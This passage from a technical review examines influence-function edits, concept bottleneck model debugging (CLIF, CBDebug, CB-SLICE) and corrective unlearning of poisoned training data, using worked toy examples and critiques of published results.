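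The PBRF can also help diagnose a bad edit. If the edited g is far from the PBRF, the cause is linearisation or the approximate Hessian, and smaller steps or better curvature estimates may help. If the edited g is close to the PBRF but far from the retrained models, a better Hessian approximation will not help. The test takes substantial computation, since Bae and colleagues found each PBRF by training for half as many epochs as the original run.

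### Better curvature estimates

Much of the work since 2025 has tried to improve the approximate Hessian. *Better Hessians Matter* found, in a controlled classification setting, that better approximations consistently gave better influence scores. This was not obvious beforehand, because influence functions already rest on questionable assumptions. Most of the error came from the difference between K-FAC's eigenvalues and the more accurate ones that EK-FAC uses. This supports the choice of EK-FAC over K-FAC for ECBM, but the experiment measured the quality of influence scores, not of edited models.

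More accurate curvature mainly reduces the solver error, which was among the smallest gaps in Bae and colleagues' experiments. But their solver used the whole Gauss–Newton matrix. EK-FAC simplifies that matrix, so its error could be larger than the one in the table. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* points out two simplifications beyond those described earlier. Programs usually draw only one random label per input when estimating the curvature. In convolutional layers, EK-FAC also assumes that derivatives at different positions in the image are uncorrelated and that their statistics are the same everywhere. Knee x-rays seem a poor match for the last assumption, because the joint is in roughly the same place in every image.

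*Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025) also notes that EK-FAC covers only linear and convolutional layers, not attention or normalisation layers. A standard ResNet-18 has about 9,600 parameters in its normalisation layers, less than 0.1% of the total, but each one scales or shifts a whole channel. Unless the developer handles these parameters separately, an EK-FAC edit leaves them at their old values, while retraining would change them.

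The same paper ranks EK-FAC near the top of the large-scale methods for fidelity to the exact influence function. TRAK ranks lower, and a simple comparison of gradients ranks last. The lower-ranked methods can be good enough for deciding which examples to inspect, but an edit can't directly use a similarity score between two gradients, because the score doesn't determine how far to move the parameters.

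Damping remains a problem for all methods that invert a curvature matrix. *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* treats it as a setting to tune. This is sensible for ranking, because shrinking every estimate equally does not change the order. An edit also needs the right scale, so the developer should choose the damping by comparing edited and retrained models, not by how well the scores rank examples.

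### Differentiating through training, and averaging over seeds

Another approach applies the chain rule to every step of the original training run instead of using the Hessian at the end. It calculates how the final parameters would respond to a small change in an example's weight in the loss, with the starting point and data order fixed. This approach doesn't assume that training converged, and it needs no damping to invert a Hessian. But the developer needs a record of the training run or has to repeat it.

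However, this method still extrapolates from a small change to a complete deletion. If the weight that affects only x-ray B is trained from 0 with a step size of 0.1 and half the squared error, it reaches 0.995 after 50 steps. It would still end up close to 1 if B counted slightly less in the loss, so its derivative with respect to how much B counts is only about 0.03. The method therefore predicts that deleting B would lower the weight by 0.03, to about 0.97, but retraining without B leaves it at 0. Even an exact derivative of the training run fails for a memorised example like B, because the final weight barely changes until B is almost completely removed from the loss.

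An example's effect also depends on the random seed. Averaging over many seeds measures its effect on the training procedure more reliably, which helps a developer choose which labels to check before the next full training run. But the developer has only one trained model to edit. If that model learned something from an example that most other runs would not have, subtracting the average effect would leave part of it in place.

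## CLIF and CBDebug: tracing errors to training data, then relabelling or retraining

A developer who doesn't trust an influence function to set a model's parameters can still use it to decide what to change in the training data. CLIF (2026) scores the training examples and concepts behind a prediction. CBDebug (2026) uses an expert's objections to certain concepts to reweight the training images, then retrains the model.

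### How CLIF scores examples and concepts

*CLIF* (concept-level influence functions; Sun, Xu and colleagues, 2026) applies influence functions to concept bottleneck models that read text. A language model such as BERT turns a restaurant review into a list of numbers. One layer converts these into scores for concepts such as whether the reviewer liked the service, and a linear function f predicts the star rating from those scores.

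The score of a training example for a given test example is

−∇L(test) · H⁻¹ ∇L(training)

This score is the rate at which the test loss changes as the training example gains weight, so a negative score means that the example helps. The results in the paper use the opposite convention, with negative scores for the most harmful examples. A developer who applied that convention to scores from the formula would discard the most useful examples.

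For concept j, the score is

∂ŷ/∂cⱼ × [∇L · H⁻¹ ∇L]

where ŷ is the prediction, cⱼ is the concept score and both gradients belong to the same example. The bracket is the same for every concept, and it is positive if the loss curves upwards in every direction. The ranking of concepts for one example therefore depends only on ∂ŷ/∂cⱼ, which in a linear f is just the weight on concept j. A developer can read that ranking off the weights without computing a Hessian.

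### A test with 100 wrong labels

The main dataset is CEBaB, a set of short restaurant reviews annotated for four aspects: food, service, noise and ambiance (Abraham and D'Oosterlinck, 2022). Sun and colleagues train on 1,755 reviews and test on 1,685. They report 13 concepts but don't explain where the other nine came from.

They gave 100 randomly chosen reviews obviously wrong labels, then set those reviews' weights to zero. The table shows the accuracy of the predicted ratings in per cent.

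| Language model | Correct labels | 100 wrong labels | Weights set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 68.13 | 66.13 | 68.11 |
| BERT | 71.28 | 68.78 | 71.29 |
| RoBERTa | 71.51 | 68.61 | 71.38 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 82.68 | 80.53 | 82.65 |
| Llama 3.2-3B | 84.35 | 82.27 | 84.32 |

The recovery is almost complete, but Sun and colleagues had corrupted the reviews themselves, so they already knew which weights to reset. They conclude that the influence function "can accurately identify misleading samples", but don't report how many of the 100 reviews they would have found using the scores.

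It is also unclear what changed in the model. Setting a review's weight to zero alters the loss, but the parameters stay the same until someone retrains the model or applies an edit such as θ₀ + H⁻¹ Σ ∇L. Sun and colleagues say the recovery requires no retraining, but they give no formula for updating the parameters. They also don't compare the result with a model retrained on the other 1,655 reviews, so the experiment doesn't measure fidelity to retraining.

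A second test used Yelp reviews with the two larger language models. The wrong labels lowered both models' accuracy by exactly 2.15 points, and both finished exactly 0.04 points below their starting accuracy. With 500 test reviews, the accuracy of a single run must be a multiple of 0.2 points, but none of the six reported accuracies is. They could be averages over many runs, but the paper doesn't mention multiple runs.

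Relabelling seems to have had a weaker effect than reweighting. Sun and colleagues changed the labels of the three most harmful CEBaB reviews and recomputed their scores. The worst score went from −25.39 to −19.71, so the review was still harmful under its new label. If a wrong label had been the problem, correcting it should have made the review helpful. They don't report how relabelling these reviews affected accuracy.

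The scores seem to find related examples. For a test review that praised the service and promised a return visit, the most influential training review did the same. Such matches can help someone understand a prediction, though the paper shows only three.

### A bird classifier that relies on the background

Some faults come from misleading correlations in the training data rather than from wrong labels. In Waterbirds, a synthetic dataset, 95% of the training images of waterbirds have water in the background, and 95% of the training images of landbirds have land. A model can classify most of these images by the background alone, but it will then misclassify a duck in a wood.

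Consider a simplified version, with as many waterbirds as landbirds. The concept predictor g gives each of three concepts a score of 0 or 1:

- "Water" is always correct.
- "Beach" agrees with "water" on 90% of images, whatever the bird.
- "Webbed feet" matches the class for 80% of birds, whatever the background.

We fit the linear label predictor f with squared error to a target of 1 for waterbirds and 0 for landbirds. It predicts a waterbird if its output is above 0.5. An expert looks at the trained model and marks "water" as spurious. The table compares three responses.

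| Method | Weight on water | Weight on beach | Weight on webbed feet | Overall accuracy | Accuracy for waterbirds on land |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.81 | 0 | 0.16 | 95% | 0% |
| Delete "water", change nothing else | none | 0 | 0.16 | 50% | 0% |
| Retrain f on the same images | none | 0.57 | 0.36 | 86% | 10% |
| Retrain f on reweighted images | none | 0 | 0.60 | 80% | 80% |

Deletion alone fails because it makes f process every image as if the background were land. Webbed feet then raise the output only to 0.17, so f classifies every bird as a landbird. Refitting just the intercept would bring accuracy to 80% for every combination of bird and background, but only because f gave no weight to "beach".

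Retraining on the same images brings the shortcut back through "beach". The original f gave "beach" a weight of 0 because "water" carried the same information more reliably. With "water" removed, "beach" is the best remaining predictor of the class, and its weight rises to 0.57. The expert had no reason to mark "beach", since the original model didn't use it.

Hu and colleagues try to match this retrained model when they remove a concept, even a spurious one. In the example, an edit that matched it perfectly would still misclassify 90% of the waterbirds on land. A real g could raise this error rate, because leakage lets the score for "webbed feet" carry information about the background.

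CLIF's scores would not lead to a repair by relabelling either. For a web-footed waterbird on land, the most harmful training images are landbirds that g wrongly scored as having webbed feet, and their class labels are already correct. The most helpful images are other web-footed waterbirds on land, which suggests giving such images more weight, as the repair in the last row of the table does.

In that row, each bird on its usual background counts 0.53 times and each bird on the other background counts 10 times. Class and background are then unrelated in the weighted data, so "beach" doesn't help f predict the class and its weight is zero, although nobody marked it. Overall accuracy falls from 95% to 80% on data like the training set, where the background predicts the class well.

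### From a marked concept to weighted images

Calculating those weights required knowing the background of every image, and real datasets often lack such labels. *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models Through Removal and Retraining* (Enouen and Galhotra, 2026) uses the expert's feedback to create a substitute. Its method, CBDebug, removes the concepts that the expert marks but still uses them to label the training images. If the expert marks "lake" and "forest", the strength of those concepts in each image serves as that image's auxiliary label.

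CBDebug then uses permutation weighting. It shuffles the auxiliary labels among the images, which breaks their connection with the classes. It then trains a classifier to tell real pairs of class and auxiliary label from shuffled ones. A waterbird with a strong "forest" score is rare among the real pairs and more common among the shuffled ones, so it gets a large weight. In the standard form, the weight is q/(1 − q), where q is the classifier's probability that the pair is shuffled. For a waterbird on land in the simplified example, an ideal classifier would give q = 0.91 and a weight of 10.

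Enouen and Galhotra report the average weights produced by one user's feedback on Waterbirds. The last column below gives the weights that would make class and background completely unrelated, calculated from the numbers of images.

| Group | Training images | Average weight | Weight for full balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 1.1 | 0.8 |
| Landbirds on water | 184 | 2.9 | 5.2 |
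| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 7.1 | 14.7 |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 0.6 | 0.3 |

The method found the right groups without seeing the background labels, but it corrected only part of the imbalance. In the weighted data, about 61% of waterbirds are on water, compared with 12% of landbirds. The original figures were 95% and 5%.

CBDebug also alters some of the images, mainly those with low weights, which mostly show birds on their usual background. It adds a marked concept to these images and keeps the class label. For example, it might blend a picture of a forest into an image of a waterbird on a lake. This gives the model more examples in which the background doesn't match the class.

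### What CBDebug retrains

Enouen and Galhotra tested two designs. The first was the post-hoc concept bottleneck model described in the section on removing concepts, here with concepts from text. They froze its image network and concept layer and retrained only f. The second was PIP-Net, which learns its own concepts as recurring image patches. They fine-tuned all of PIP-Net for 30 epochs, half as many as in its main training stage.

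They compared CBDebug with only removing the marked concepts, and with removing them and then retraining in the ordinary way. For PIP-Net they also tried ProtoPDebug, an earlier method that penalises the network for responding to marked patches. Six computer science graduate students marked the concepts. Besides Waterbirds, they worked on MetaShift, where the task is to tell cats from dogs and the misleading cue is whether the scene is indoors or outdoors.

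The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent. For Waterbirds, the test images fall into four groups by bird and background, and worst-group accuracy is the lowest accuracy among the four.

| Method | PIP-Net, Waterbirds | PIP-Net, MetaShift | Post-hoc, Waterbirds | Post-hoc, MetaShift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 71.9 ± 2.7 | 52.4 ± 2.0 | 25.8 ± 3.0 | 84.5 ± 2.2 |
| Removal only | 74.4 ± 2.2 | 55.0 ± 2.6 | 13.9 ± 15.8 | 73.9 ± 15.0 |
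| Removal and ordinary retraining | 72.5 ± 1.0 | 53.3 ± 2.1 | 33.2 ± 6.4 | 84.4 ± 2.7 |
| ProtoPDebug | 71.6 ± 1.9 | 52.4 ± 1.4 | not applicable | not applicable |
| CBDebug, new weights only | 74.2 ± 4.8 | 56.1 ± 1.3 | 55.6 ± 15.2 | 87.3 ± 1.8 |
| CBDebug | 79.4 ± 4.3 | 57.3 ± 3.1 | 51.9 ± 16.2 | 89.3 ± 1.3 |

The third row matters most for editing because only f changes in the post-hoc model, so ordinary retraining gives exactly the model that a concept-removal edit is meant to approximate. Retraining raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds by 7 points, while CBDebug raised it by 26. On MetaShift, retraining made no difference, while CBDebug raised worst-group accuracy by almost 5 points.

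The concepts that f relied on show why. Before the edit, "harbor" and "lake" were among the five most important concepts for waterbirds. After removal and ordinary retraining, "water" was in the top five. For cats in MetaShift, "bedroom" replaced "bookcase". After CBDebug, the top five concepts for waterbirds were all features of the bird, such as a hooked beak and a duck-like body.

Removal alone reduced the post-hoc model's accuracy on both datasets. Enouen and Galhotra suggest that this model uses so few concepts, roughly 10 to 30, that it neglects other relevant ones in favour of the shortcut. Removing the shortcut then leaves it little to classify with. PIP-Net, which uses 100 to 200 concepts, improved slightly after removal. *Debugging Concept Bottlenecks Through Intervention*, an earlier workshop paper by Enouen and Galhotra (2025), gives the related reason that removal is not enough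 if the concept predictor lacks some of the concepts it needs or mixes several together.

These gains vary a lot. The post-hoc result on Waterbirds has a standard deviation of 16 points over six sessions, which shared three starting models. Most of that gain came from the new weights, since also altering the images lowered the mean slightly. For PIP-Net on Waterbirds, combining new weights with altered images did better than either alone.

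Enouen and Galhotra also replaced the students with a language model, GPT-3.5-turbo, and added two datasets. On CelebA, where the task was to recognise hair colour and the misleading cue was gender, worst-group accuracy rose from 8.7% to 51.3%, compared with 22.2% after ordinary retraining. But average accuracy fell from 76.2% to 68.7%. On ISIC, a set of skin lesion photographs containing rulers, ink marks and other distractions, AUROC rose from 39.3 to 58.0 ± 11.6. Guessing gives an AUROC of 50, so even the repaired model performed close to chance.

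### Computing time and human time

In the post-hoc model, CBDebug takes little more computation than refitting f. The extra work is fitting the classifiers for the weights, with five shuffles and five splits of the data, and preparing the altered images. An influence function would therefore save almost no computation. Fine-tuning PIP-Net takes substantial computation, so a direct edit to g would be far quicker if it could reach the same result.

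Someone also has to find the spurious concepts. With PIP-Net, students looked through the patches for each concept, and pairs of students agreed on 98% of the concepts for Waterbirds and 82% for MetaShift. For the post-hoc model, they agreed on only about 50%. The method also assumes that a concept is spurious for the whole task, so it can't directly handle a case like the dogs and tables in the pruning experiment, where a concept was misleading for one class and useful for others.

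Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026), in *CB-SLICE*, object that finding such concepts takes substantial human supervision. Their method automates part of the search by collecting the validation images that a model misclassifies, grouping those with similar concept scores, and listing the concepts most responsible for each group. They report that it finds known biases better than earlier methods.

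However, CB-SLICE could miss the fault in the simplified bird example. It assumes that systematic errors must come from wrong concept predictions, but in the example "water" is always predicted correctly and the error lies in the weight that f gives it. To choose which concepts to examine, CB-SLICE sets each one to 0 and to 1, measures how much the final prediction changes, and weights the two changes by the probabilities that g gives to absence and presence. If g is certain that there is no water, only the change from setting "water" to 0 counts, and that change is zero because "water" is already 0. CB-SLICE will therefore give a low score to a shortcut that g recognises with near certainty, however much f depends on it.

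### Choosing a better target for the edit

An influence function doesn't have to imitate retraining on the same images. If CBDebug gives training example i a new weight uᵢ, the corresponding edit is

edited parameters = θ₀ − H⁻¹ Σ (uᵢ − 1) ∇Lᵢ(θ₀)

This edit aims to produce a model without the shortcut, but it changes the image weights a lot. In the simplified example, with "water" still in the model, retraining on the reweighted images would lower the weight on "water" from 0.81 to 0 and raise the weight on webbed feet from 0.16 to 0.60. The influence function gives −0.67 and 1.40. It overshoots because it uses the old Hessian, which comes from data in which birds on unusual backgrounds hardly count. The edited f would still classify 80% of each group correctly, because webbed feet now outweigh everything else. A Newton step with the Hessian of the reweighted loss gives the correct weights.

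Refitting f is simpler than either method. Nobody has published a study comparing an edit of this kind with CBDebug's retraining for a deep g. Such a study would need to measure both worst-group accuracy and closeness to the retrained model, since an edit could do well on one and badly on the other.

Experiments on manipulated data confirm that retraining can be the wrong standard, as with the planted x-rays in the section on deleting examples. In *Corrective Machine Unlearning* (2024), only 1% of the training data was manipulated. Even when the developer had identified 80% of the manipulated examples, retraining without that 80% did not remove the manipulation's effects.

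An edit can sometimes do better than that retrained model. In the same experiments, Selective Synaptic Dampening, which changes the parameters directly, removed the effect of one poisoning attack when the developer had identified only 10% of the poisoned examples. It would have scored poorly on a test of fidelity, because a model retrained without that 10% would still have been poisoned. But the method also significantly lowered overall accuracy, and it failed completely against a different manipulation that confused classes with each other.
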